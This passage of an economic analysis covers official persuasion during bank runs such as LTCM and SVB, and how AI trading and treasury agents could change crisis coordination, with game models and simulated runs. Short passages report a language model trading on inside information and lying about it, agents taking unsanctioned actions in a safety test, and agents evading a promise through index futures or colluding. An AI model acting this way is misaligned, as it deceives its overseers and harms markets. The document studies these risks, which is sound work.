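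The whole process took 26 days. The long first stage was partly avoidable, because the fund's partners had phoned McDonough early in September. Investors had noticed too. Furfine cites a study by Kho, Lee and Stulz, which found that the share prices of the future rescuers fell sharply around 2 September, while those of other large banks did not. The last stage may not have been urgent, because creditors had little reason to seize collateral once they knew the money was coming. The remaining five days were spent verifying, convening and agreeing.

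Officials have persuaded firms faster when they asked for less. In October 1987 they needed about a day. Everyone had watched the market fall, so there was nothing to verify. The banks also did not have to negotiate common terms, because each could go on lending to its own customers. In Korea the banks' first promise was only temporary, which left the lasting terms for later. Asking for a short standstill first looks like a good way to save time, provided firms believe the others will observe it.

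Even a weekend can be too short when the terms are complicated. The firms at the Lehman meeting took from Friday evening to Sunday morning to agree in outline, then ran out of time to solve the guarantee problem. The First Republic rescue took six days, from the start of the run on Friday 10 March 2023 to the announcement of the 11 banks' deposits. According to the St. Louis Fed, customers withdrew about 57% of the bank's deposits in total, including 14% that Friday and 23% on the Monday. So nearly two thirds of the withdrawn money had left by the end of Monday, three days before the announcement.

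### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB failed in less time than officials had taken to organise any of these rescues except the lending of 1987. It had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, its parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. That night and early on Friday, the bank told supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more that day. California's regulator closed it that morning.

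Noticing the run took most of Thursday. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, said the bank had reported stable deposits that morning. He learned of the withdrawals late in the afternoon and of "essentially a bank run" in the evening, according to Kitco's *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (2023). Supervisors had also been slow in the preceding months. They formally criticised the bank's handling of interest rate risk in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they finished. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review blames a supervisory approach that was "too deliberative" and depended on consensus.

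SVB could not get emergency cash in time either. It asked for an unusually large loan from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of a group of institutions that lend to banks against mortgages and other collateral. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* recounts that the request came too late in the day, because these institutions raise the money by issuing debt and can generally do so only while markets are open. SVB turned down a smaller loan and asked to have $20 billion of collateral moved to the Fed, which could lend against it. Fed staff and the bank worked through the night, but the transfers did not arrive in time for SVB to meet the payments it owed, according to the state regulator's notice in Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. Closed markets give people time to talk, but they can also delay a loan that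 would stop a run.

Even if the collateral had arrived and the Fed had lent the full $20 billion against it, SVB would still have needed depositors to cancel about $80 billion of withdrawals overnight to open on Friday. If each depositor had held as much as the average of the top ten, officials would have had to persuade more than 60 of them. The true number would have been far higher, since those ten held only 8% of the deposits. Persuading the depositors was therefore never realistic, and persuading a few large banks to lend, as in 1987, would have required those banks to verify SVB's condition by morning.

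Officials did have a weekend after the failure, and on Sunday 12 March they guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature. According to Kitco's *TIMELINE-Tech pressure, Yellen everywhere* (2023), they explained the plan to members of Congress that evening, and President Biden spoke just after nine on Monday morning. Yet Cipriani and colleagues found runs at 19 other banks that Monday. Money left throughout the day, so these were not just orders queued over the weekend. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, and customers elsewhere had to guess whether the government would do the same for them. Most of the 22 banks that the study found had suffered runs survived, by borrowing rather than selling their bonds.

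### How new was the speed?

The St. Louis Fed compares the worst US bank runs since 1984. Its figures for SVB and Signature include withdrawals that customers requested for the next business day, by which time the banks had closed.

| Bank | Run began | Share withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days |
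| Wachovia | September 2008 | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 25%, and 62% requested | 1 day, and the next |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 20%, and 9% requested | 1 day, and the next |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

Depositors at SVB knew each other, shared investors and compared notes in real time, which probably did more to speed up the run than smartphones did. Large companies could already instruct their banks by computer in the late 1970s. During the run on Continental Illinois in 1984, the lobby stayed calm while staff in the wire room watched the electronic withdrawals. The St. Louis Fed estimates that later technology let households and small businesses withdraw a few hours, or a day or two, sooner. It finds little sign that technology delayed anyone's withdrawal by several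 days in 1984 or 2008.

The payment records support this account. Cipriani and colleagues counted a bank as suffering a run if its net outflow on some day exceeded five standard deviations of its usual level. At those banks, the value of outgoing wire payments rose much more than their number, so a few large depositors must have accounted for most of the money. Payments through the slower system that households mostly use looked much the same as on other days. But the paper also cites research that links exposure to Twitter and reliance on digital banking to greater stress at banks that March. Both findings make sense if social media mainly helped large depositors decide faster. Wires had been quick for decades, and the slow part was people hearing the news and deciding what to do. A firm hands that part over when it lets an AI agent manage its cash.

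### Shorter nights and working weekends

Several changes are removing the hours in which money cannot move, with or without AI. In the summer of 2023, the Fed introduced FedNow, an instant payment system for households and small firms. Moneyness' *Does FedNow mean quicker bank runs?* (2023), a blog post from the month of SVB's failure, disputes the fear that FedNow will speed up runs. The evidence from that month supports the post, since households hardly took part in the runs and large depositors already had a system that settled each payment at once. Silvergate's clients also seem to have taken about a week to leave, even though they had their own instant network, while SVB's customers took a day.

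But FedNow removes a delay of up to two days on ordinary retail payments, and it never closes. The large-value system that companies used in 2023 closed at weekends, so when SVB failed on a Friday, officials had until Monday to respond. If companies start moving large sums through systems that are always open, depositors could empty a bank on a Saturday while officials were still working out how to contact the people they needed.

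Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and Cboe's EDGX exchange scheduled 23-hour share trading, five days a week, to begin on Sunday 6 December 2026. Trading runs from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, with a one-hour pause each evening from Monday to Thursday, according to EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026). Two other exchanges, MEMX and 24X, aimed for the same date but still depended on approvals and on market infrastructure being ready. The nightly break, previously from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., shrinks from eight hours to one, and a 49-hour weekend break remains.

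Officials used the night during the LTCM talks. McDonough flew in from London around midnight and spent the early hours phoning foreign central banks. Under the new schedule, share trading would have resumed half an hour after the 13 firms first sat down. This would have mattered less for LTCM, which held mostly bonds and derivatives, than for Archegos. Archegos's brokers held shares and had their only joint call on a Thursday evening, so the new schedule would have given them one night less.

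Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US share volume from April to June 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). No broker could have sold Archegos's enormous blocks of shares in such a thin market. But the same analyst warns that thin trading can bring larger price moves, especially under stress. A modest sale at 2 a.m. might therefore push a price down sharply, and every other lender would see the new price before an official had convened anyone.

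The 49-hour weekend is longer than the day and a half between the first LTCM meeting and the deal. But it helps only if the trouble becomes critical on a Friday and officials have already verified the facts.

### Is persuasion just a quiet order?

Persuasion is open to objections even when officials have enough time for it. The first is that firms may not really be free to refuse a request from officials who can hurt them. The relationship that makes firms cooperate also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they had a choice.

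The clearest documented threat came in December 2008. Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch but considered pulling out when it discovered that Merrill's losses were much larger than expected. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, warned Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, that the Fed could remove him and the board if the bank pulled out. Both men later described the warning to investigators or to Congress. The bank completed the purchase on 1 January, and shareholders learned only two weeks later how large the losses were and that the government was putting in another $20 billion.

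The purchases of government bonds in the euro area are a less visible example with larger sums. In months of heavy refinancing, domestic banks' holdings of their own government's bonds grew by 7.1 percentage points more than those of foreign-owned banks. The crisis lasted 18.6 months for the average bank, and about half the months were heavy ones. Over that period, Ongena and colleagues estimate, persuasion added €116.6 billion to the €179.4 billion of such bonds that the 46 domestic banks held at the start. The median bank's holdings would have risen from 3.8% to 6.3% of its assets. The calculation is rough and the comparison group has only 14 foreign-owned banks, but even half the amount would be a large transfer of risk that no parliament voted on. The banks became more exposed to their governments just when those governments looked least able to pay. A default would have brought down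 banks that the government might then have had to rescue.

The effect faded as the need for it eased. After the European Central Bank announced its government bond-buying programme in September 2012, Ongena and colleagues no longer found a difference between domestic and foreign-owned banks in months of heavy refinancing. This is evidence against the fear that governments will never stop pressuring banks once they start.

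### Accountability and the law

A phone call from an official is harder to challenge than an order, which a firm can contest in court, or a loan of public money, which a legislature can debate. The House banking committee held a hearing on LTCM only after the deal (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *Hedge Fund Operations*, 1998). The Fed's role drew a lot of criticism although it had spent nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). McDonough's timetable shows that officials can at least account for such a rescue afterwards. Dozens of separate phone calls would be harder to account for, and nobody has published a record of any in the euro area.

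Competition law is a problem for the firms because a standstill is an agreement among competitors. An official's encouragement does not necessarily protect them. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and held that tacit approval from government employees gave them no immunity. Creditors who agree to wait for money they are already owed probably face less legal risk, since competition set the terms of those loans. A joint promise not to sell a share is riskier because it directly affects a market price. A legislature could exempt such agreements in advance, but if it has not, a firm's lawyers are unlikely to settle the question overnight.

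Directors must also act in the interests of their own company, not of the financial system. An LTCM creditor could defend its $300 million contribution as the cheapest way to protect its other positions, and courts generally give directors wide latitude in such judgements. A contribution made to please a supervisor, or one the company conceals, is harder to defend. Bank of America later paid $2.43 billion to settle claims that it had misled shareholders about the Merrill purchase.

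### Moral hazard and the defenders' reply

In *Bailout of Long-Term Capital ... A Bad Precedent?*, a column written during the 2008 crisis, Tyler Cowen argued that the 1998 rescue had taught creditors to expect the Fed's protection whenever a collapse threatened the wider credit system, and that they then lent more carelessly. He conceded that the reckless lending had many other causes. The direct evidence, a fall in overnight rates that Furfine found, is ambiguous. Franklin Edwards, an economist whom Furfine cites, thought the rescue would probably not extend the safety net. He worried more that regulators have an obvious bias towards preventing any crisis on their own watch and leaving their successors to deal with the consequences of extra risk-taking.

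The Fed's defenders deny that the LTCM rescue was a bailout. The fund's original owners lost nearly everything, and the creditors paid with their own money. A commentator in American Banker argued that the government seemed to have done no more than organise the creditors. McDonough testified that he might have judged the risks differently if credit markets had not already been under such strain after Russia's default. On this view, persuasion does little harm if officials keep it for rare emergencies and the people who took the risks still lose their money.

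Defenders can also point to the alternatives. Edwards suggested that if LTCM's collapse had threatened banks' solvency, regulators would have had to relax their capital rules or close or recapitalise some large institutions. Ongena and colleagues see a benefit even in the euro area. When frightened investors refuse to buy a government's bonds, its borrowing costs rise, which can cause the default they fear. Domestic banks that keep buying the bonds may prevent this.

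This reply is convincing for a case like LTCM, where the firms that paid were protecting themselves and the public soon learned what had happened. It is weaker for the euro area, where a bank that needed its government's help could hardly refuse. The Federal Reserve History's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* instead concludes from 1998 that the financial system needs an established mechanism for dealing with fire sales, so that the Fed does not have to organise a private solution at the last minute. Legislators could debate such a mechanism before a crisis, and it would not depend on the right people being awake.

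## What changes when the decision is delegated to an AI agent?

In late 2026, an official who wanted a large trading firm to stop selling could still phone someone with the power to stop it. Many firms used AI agents, but few let them decide what to trade. Most of what economists have written about delegating decisions to AI agents in a crisis is therefore about an arrangement that hardly exists yet, and is based more on theory than on real events.

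### How far has delegation gone?

The Bank of England published its fourth AI survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Firms still made limited use of AI to trade autonomously, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that some 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

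Breeden had given much the same account in June, citing *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body. *AI in Trading* draws on discussions with FMSB members, who knew of no fully autonomous trading system and understood that nobody was using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to trade directly. In one illustrative case, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news into a signal. Other models use the signal to set prices, and automatic limits check each trade before it reaches the market. FMSB's members would be subject to any new rules, so they have a reason to describe their systems as well controlled, but the UK survey is consistent with their account.

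Figures for the European Union are older. Its securities regulator, ESMA, surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025, and they reported 836 uses of AI. Ten of these were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, according to ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). About 140 of the 836 uses involved agents, mostly for internal work, and firms said roughly 14 of those ran with no human in the loop. However, 44% of the firms were in Portugal or Malta and most had fewer than 50 staff, so the survey may have missed much of what the largest trading firms do.

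Firms have gone furthest with agents that do research. At the Atlanta Fed's May 2026 conference panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, Hariom Tatsat of Barclays said agents had improved a great deal in the previous few months. Tatsat expected investment firms to use them to retrieve data, generate ideas and perhaps write the code that executes trades. A research agent may influence what a firm wants to do in a crisis, but a person still makes the decision and can take a call from an official.

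Agents that manage a bank's cash would matter more to officials than trading algorithms, but less is known about them. ESMA asked about securities business, so a bank could give agents much of its treasury work without increasing the count of trading algorithms. The treasurer stays in charge if an agent only forecasts tomorrow's cash needs, but an agent that can also withdraw funding from other banks could start a run.

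### How AI changes the game

Danielsson and Uthemann add AI investors to their game, in which investors choose whether to run or stay. If investors can measure the system's resilience, θ, almost exactly, they all run when θ is below c/b, where c is the cost of staying and b is what staying earns if there is no crisis. AI could change this game by giving investors more accurate information and more information in common, and by letting them act faster.

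More accurate readings leave the threshold at c/b but make investors behave more uniformly on each side of it. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and a reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. A quarter of investors run at θ = 0.55 and the system survives, while three quarters run at θ = 0.45 and it fails. If readings can be wrong by only 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45.

Better information therefore prevents some needless withdrawals, but it also makes a real run more complete. To save the system at θ = 0.45, an official needs more than 55% of the market to stay. With the rough readings, 25% would stay anyway because they think the system is stronger than it is. With the accurate readings, the official has to persuade more than 55% to stay.

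AI investors may also have more information in common, since they learn from similar data and use similar models. If a public signal is accurate enough compared with private ones, the game no longer has a single outcome. At the same θ, everyone might run or everyone might stay, depending on how they expect others to respond to the signal. Danielsson and Uthemann treat this as a danger, but it is also when an official could help most, because a public request to wait might lead everyone to expect the others to stay.

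These two effects partly offset each other. If AI improves investors' private readings, the shared signal must become even better to dominate them. Thierry Foucault of HEC Paris told the Atlanta Fed panel that one online marketplace alone offers more than 4,000 data sets, so funds using the same algorithm might still receive different signals. AI suppliers are much less varied. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), and three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. Nobody has yet shown whether shared suppliers or varied data matter more in a crisis.

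### The effect of speed

To represent speed, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI investor who tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability *p*. A human who fails gets the same payoff as someone who stayed. If AI investors make up a share µ of the market, the crisis threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ]

The table uses c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Its last column shows how much of the market would have to commit to staying to rule out a crisis at θ = 0.25, assuming the committed firms have the same mix of humans and AI as the rest.

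| AI share of investors (µ) | Money that gets out if everyone tries to run | Crisis threshold (θ*) | Commitment needed at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.30 | over 58% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.40 | over 69% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | over 75% |

A system with a resilience of 0.45 is safe when all the investors are human but fails when they are all AI. An official trying to arrange a standstill at θ = 0.25 needs three quarters of investors to commit if they are all AI, compared with less than three fifths if they are all human.

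The threshold rises because AI investors' withdrawals succeed more often than those of slower humans. The risk of failure doesn't discourage humans from trying to withdraw, since a failed attempt costs nothing extra. Humans and AI investors therefore follow the same rule and try to leave when they put the chance of no crisis below c/b. An investor at the threshold considers every share of investors trying to leave, from none to all, equally likely. If everyone is human, the share of money that gets out is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, so the chance that it stays below θ is θ/0.6. That chance equals 0.5 when θ is 0.30. If half the market is AI, the top of the range rises to 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.40.

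In their appendix, Danielsson and Uthemann instead attribute the increase to humans expecting AI investors to act first, which gives humans more reason to run. But this game doesn't reward going first, because everyone who gets out receives 0. The appendix's general formula also gives a threshold of c/b for any AI share when humans and AI have the same costs and benefits, so the increase has to come from the success rate. The race to the exit is real, as the losses of Archegos's slower lenders show, and it would presumably make matters worse, but the formula doesn't account for it.

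Anything that helps humans withdraw has the same effect as AI. If instant payments or longer trading hours raised p from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.40 without any AI, the same as if half the investors were AI with p still at 0.6. AI adds little where people can already withdraw easily. With p = 0.95, replacing all the human investors with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50. Large depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could already send wires, so faster execution alone might not have changed much. The slow part of that run was the time people spent noticing trouble and deciding what to do, which the model leaves out.

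The model does not represent time. Everyone chooses once, so it cannot show whether a run takes a week or a minute. It also does not include an official who might persuade investors to stay. In a note for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the same two economists predict that crises which once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, because AI systems absorb news in seconds, watch each other's trades and treat a rival's exit as confirmation of trouble. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument that the formula does not support.

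### Which conditions for persuasion would survive?

In past crises, officials needed time, a few people who could commit their firms, promises that others could check, and a relationship that would continue. Time is the condition that AI agents threaten most directly. Danielsson suggests a rough timetable in which agents react to data within milliseconds or seconds, funding disappears over minutes or hours, and the official response takes days or weeks. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Even the quickest success, in October 1987, took officials about a day.

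Agents might also run sooner because they expect officials to be slow. Danielsson argues that a private AI system is more likely to run if it expects no timely help. If so, persuasion could become less effective even before officials contact any firms, because firms stay partly because they believe someone will organise the others.

People can still commit a firm when an AI agent does its trading. FMSB wants every trading agent to have one named owner for its code and another for its business use and risks. A treasurer can still promise that the bank will leave its money where it is. But the promise is useful only if the treasurer can reach the agent's controls before the agent moves the money, and someone else may own the code.

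Officials might consider calling the AI suppliers instead, since there are so few of them. A supplier could in principle change how agents behave at many banks at once, which nobody could do with human traders in 1998. But it has no right to decide what happens to its customers' money. Like the investors who advised Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, it would have plenty of influence but no power to make a promise. A mistaken update could also make every customer's agents pull out at once.

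Promises become harder to check if the firms making them do not understand their own systems. In the UK survey, only 24% of firms said they deeply understood their third-party AI, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. A bank could then break its promise unintentionally. In the standstill example with θ = 0.4, a 65% commitment stopped working when one firm in ten failed to keep it. Other lenders would see only that money was leaving and would be unlikely to wait for an explanation.

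### Persuading the firm, then controlling the agent

Authorities have always had to get firms to act in the public interest, but a firm that delegates decisions to an AI agent must also get the agent to do what the firm wants. The Systemic Risk Centre note calls this a principal–agent–AI problem and argues that the usual incentives do not work on the AI, because penalties, a damaged reputation and lost bonuses "mean nothing" to it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) explains that a trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, whereas an AI system responds only to its objective, its training, the limits on its operation and the information it receives.

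Officials could still use persuasion if AI agents placed the trades, because they never had to persuade the trading desk. Corrigan phoned the heads of the banks. In the euro area's debt crisis, the wish to return or earn a government's favour seems to have influenced banks, and banks and their managers would still have that wish if software placed the orders. But managers would lose one way of passing the pressure down, because a chief executive can threaten a trader's job but would have to change an agent's instructions, limits or objective.

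Such a change is easy to get wrong. Brunnermeier describes an AI system whose task is to earn the best return while keeping a standard measure of risk low. The measure does not show how large rare losses could be, so the system may build up the risk of such losses while its reported risk stays low. A request made in a crisis could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an official persuades a bank not to sell a falling share, and the bank forbids its agent to sell it. The agent might instead use index futures to bet against the whole market. The bank would have kept the wording of its promise, but prices would fall anyway. Human traders can do this too, but a trader who was in the room knows what the official was trying to achieve.

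Telling an AI agent to obey the rules may not ensure that it does. The Systemic Risk Centre note recounts an experiment in which researchers told a language model both to follow securities law and to maximise profit. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it. The experiment shows that a model can put profit ahead of the law when the two conflict, but a controlled test on a 2023 model cannot show how often this would happen at a bank.

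### Asymmetric understanding

When Peter Fisher visited Long-Term Capital Management, the partners knew far more about its positions than he did, a gap economists call asymmetric information. But they could explain the positions to him because both sides knew what a bond, a loan and a default were. Brunnermeier argues that AI could create a deeper problem, "asymmetric understanding", in which officials could see all of an agent's positions and even its code and still not know what it would do next.

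Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a given question. Someone understands a thing if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer. Doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it for seven decades before a scientist explained how it works in 1971, and the explanation did not change the prescription. Understanding is asymmetric when one side can reliably predict the other's responses, but the other side's best account of the first is systematically wrong.

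The standard example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in a March 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it later helped the program win. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the reason for the move. An erratic, unpredictable program may understand nothing about anyone else, so being hard to explain is not enough to create this asymmetry.

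In finance, agents could learn from everything that central banks have published, including speeches, minutes and records of past rescues, but officials could not read the agents in return. Brunnermeier concludes that this would end "constructive ambiguity", the practice of staying vague about whether a rescue will come. Vagueness can help an official who is asking private firms to pay. If Wall Street firms had used agents in 2008, and the agents had judged that the government would give in and rescue Lehman, the firms would have had less reason to contribute. Brunnermeier also suggests that large firms' agents could manoeuvre a central bank into having to provide cash, and that officials would recognise the trap only afterwards.

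Danielsson and Uthemann expect an agent to misread officials' intentions, whereas Brunnermeier expects it to read them too well. They argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis because crises are rare and each is different. Officials often do not know how they will react, so past data cannot reveal it. Either problem could undermine persuasion, but the remedies differ. Clearer signals would help an agent that misreads officials, but could also help one that is trying to outmanoeuvre them.

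There is some evidence that people cannot predict agents. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel about an experiment in which he and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in an artificial market. When the researchers changed the smallest permitted price step, the algorithms responded very differently from what economic theory predicted. But the experiment did not show that the algorithms understood the researchers, so it supports only half of Brunnermeier's idea. Brunnermeier presents the scenario as an extreme one to prepare for, thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh its risks, and lists measuring the gap in understanding as work still to do.

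### Could agents make coordination easier?

Delegation may well help officials. A bank's executives remain responsible for what its agents do, and officials can still call those executives. Once an executive has agreed to wait, the bank may be able to carry out that decision much faster than before. In 1987, a chief executive's promise had to pass through loan officers who had their own doubts about whether borrowers would repay. If all of a bank's agents take instructions from one place, a single change could redirect them all within minutes, at any hour.

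Agents' lack of fear makes them hard to punish, but it could also be useful here. A trader with a bonus at stake has a personal reason to sell before the boss's promise takes effect. An agent has no bonus to protect, and although it may have a target that rewards selling, the firm sets that target and can change it. This argument is strong for a firm that has built its controls well, but no published study has yet tested it at a bank.

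Evidence from other fields suggests that firms should not rely on instructions alone. Brunnermeier cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, published in August 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The institute was testing for dangerous behaviour and had turned off the suppliers' cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to how agents would behave in an ordinary treasury. Still, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups.

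A safer way to keep a promise is to put the limit outside the agent. FMSB describes controls that check each order before it reaches the market, such as a maximum order size or a cap on a position. A bank that has promised not to sell could set the maximum sale to zero, however the agent had interpreted the request. The limit would have to cover related markets too, or the agent could still sell index futures. A limit might hold a bank to a promise not to sell, but it can't make a bank do something new, so it could not have produced the extra lending that the Fed wanted in 1987.

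Agents might also reduce how often officials have to step in. If a shock is manageable, the best choice is often to stay or even to buy what others are selling. Danielsson points out that an agent that does so steadies the market. In the example with readings that could be wrong by 0.1, a quarter of investors ran from a system strong enough to survive, but with better readings, they did not run. An agent that can quickly tell a false report about a bank from a true one could also prevent a run like the one in Diamond's newspaper story. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse.

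Early experiments raise doubts about the first half of that prediction. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told the Atlanta Fed panel about tests of language models on seven lightly disguised financial episodes from the past century. The models tended to overreact to trivial problems and underreact to serious ones. Underreacting might slow a run, but it could also leave a bank holding assets it should have sold. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is more worried about agents acting together. He warned that they could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

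The most ambitious proposal is to let the authority's own AI system communicate directly with those of the firms. In Danielsson and Uthemann's version, it would query each firm's system about how it would respond to a possible intervention, add up the answers, send back the result and repeat the process. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but it was slower and had only two rounds. Such a link could help officials notice and verify trouble sooner than they did in 1998. It might also have revealed the full size of Archegos's positions before the fund disclosed it.

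The answers would have to be true, however, and Brunnermeier doubts that an AI system's account of its own behaviour is reliable, since the same opaque process produces both its decisions and its explanations. As Danielsson warns, an authority that uses the same few models as the banks may also miss the same dangers. It may then mistake the models' agreement for confirmation. A link that reported only positions would avoid some of these problems, because officials could check the figures against trading records. Firms would still have to agree on what to share, and with whom, before they knew which of them was in trouble, because a crisis might leave them only one evening, as it did Archegos's brokers.

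## How do AI agents behave in simulated runs?

Few firms let AI agents decide what to sell, so researchers have to simulate runs to study how such agents behave in them. They usually take a game that economists designed for human players and let software make the choices. The results depend heavily on the kind of software. Programs that learn by trial and error can all withdraw from a sound fund. Language models leave their money in a strong fund, but when the right choice depends on what the others do, only some of them withdraw.

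### A run on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulate a mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty of them never move. Each of the other 30 decides once whether to redeem, which means cashing in a share now for a certain 1, or to stay. What staying pays depends on the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1, and on how many others redeem, W:

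payoff from staying = 2 × strength × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

The 1.25 reflects the discount at which the fund must sell assets to raise cash. The investors who stay bear that loss. Below a strength of 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody redeems. Above about 0.77, it pays more than 1 even if everyone else redeems. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the others do, as it does for Diamond's depositors.

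| Strength of the fund | Staying pays, if nobody redeems | Staying pays, if the other 29 redeem | Promises to stay that would rule out a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 16 of 30 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 10 of 30 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 3 of 30 |

The last column follows from the formula. It gives the smallest standstill that would leave the other investors with no reason to redeem.

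### Why trial-and-error learners leave a sound fund

Anand and colleagues first gave the 30 decisions to programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program starts with no knowledge of the rules and keeps two scores for each level of strength, one for redeeming and one for staying. It usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random. After each round, it moves the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. The researchers trained 25 separate groups for 500,000 rounds each.

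When the fund's payoff was certain, these learners all redeemed if its strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested if it was above. An investor who assumed that each of the others had a 50% chance of redeeming would switch at the same point. The learners therefore redeemed from some funds that were only just sound.

The researchers then made the payoff risky. A fund with a strength of 0.8 now paid in full 80% of the time and paid nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages would behave as before. But the learners' behaviour changed a great deal, and they redeemed together until the strength reached about 0.85, well past the point at which staying is better whatever the others do.

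Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the "hot stove effect" in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter account of the work. The effect is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose a learner's score for staying at a strength of 0.8 is 1.6, the true average when everyone stays. Each default cuts the score by 10%, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak is almost certain to occur in half a million rounds. The learner then stops staying, so it rarely receives the good payoffs that would correct its score. Its redemptions also reduce what the others earn by staying, so their scores fall too.

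Further tests in the working paper fit this explanation. At a strength of 0.8, the learners first settled on staying and later drifted back to redeeming. Those that gave less weight to each new payoff drifted later, and the slowest had hardly moved by the end of training. When a failed fund still paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, the switching point fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. When the fund could also run out of cash, so some who redeemed got nothing, the switching point rose to about 0.95.

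No bank has been through 500,000 crises, so a bank that used such a program would have to train it on simulated ones. The simulator's builders would decide how often funds fail and how much they pay back, so they could unintentionally produce an agent that withdraws money too readily. A supervisor who looked only at the agent's objective would not notice.

### Why language models split

Anand and colleagues also gave the 30 decisions to a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. They sent it the same written description of the game 30 times, in separate calls with no communication between them, and repeated this three times. The model always redeemed from weak funds and always stayed in strong ones, and the risk of default made almost no difference. It was also good at the arithmetic. At a strength of 0.55, staying becomes the worse choice once 13.3 others redeem, and the estimates in the model's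 written reasoning averaged 13.6.

In the middle range, however, some copies redeemed and others stayed, even though all had the same instructions. The researchers used a second language model to sort the written reasoning by what each copy assumed about the other investors. At 0.55, the copies that stayed assumed everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for all. Those that redeemed assumed the others would choose the safer option or were equally likely to stay or redeem, or they prepared for the worst. Each assumption is defensible and the instructions gave no reason to prefer one, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to change the decision. As the fund's strength rose, more copies assumed the others would stay.

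In this experiment, the models' accounts of their own reasoning closely matched their choices, though Brunnermeier warns that such accounts may be unreliable. Fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of funds and money from the instructions and called the options only "Action A" and "Action B". Anand and colleagues suggest that mentioning money may bring out a caution that models learn in training, but they did not test this.

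Giving each copy slightly different information removed the disagreement about what to assume. Each copy received a private reading of the fund's strength, which could be wrong by up to 0.05, instead of the exact value. All 30 now assumed that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cut-off, which is the solution in Morris and Shin's theory. At a true strength of 0.55, differences in their readings led 16 copies to redeem and 14 to stay.

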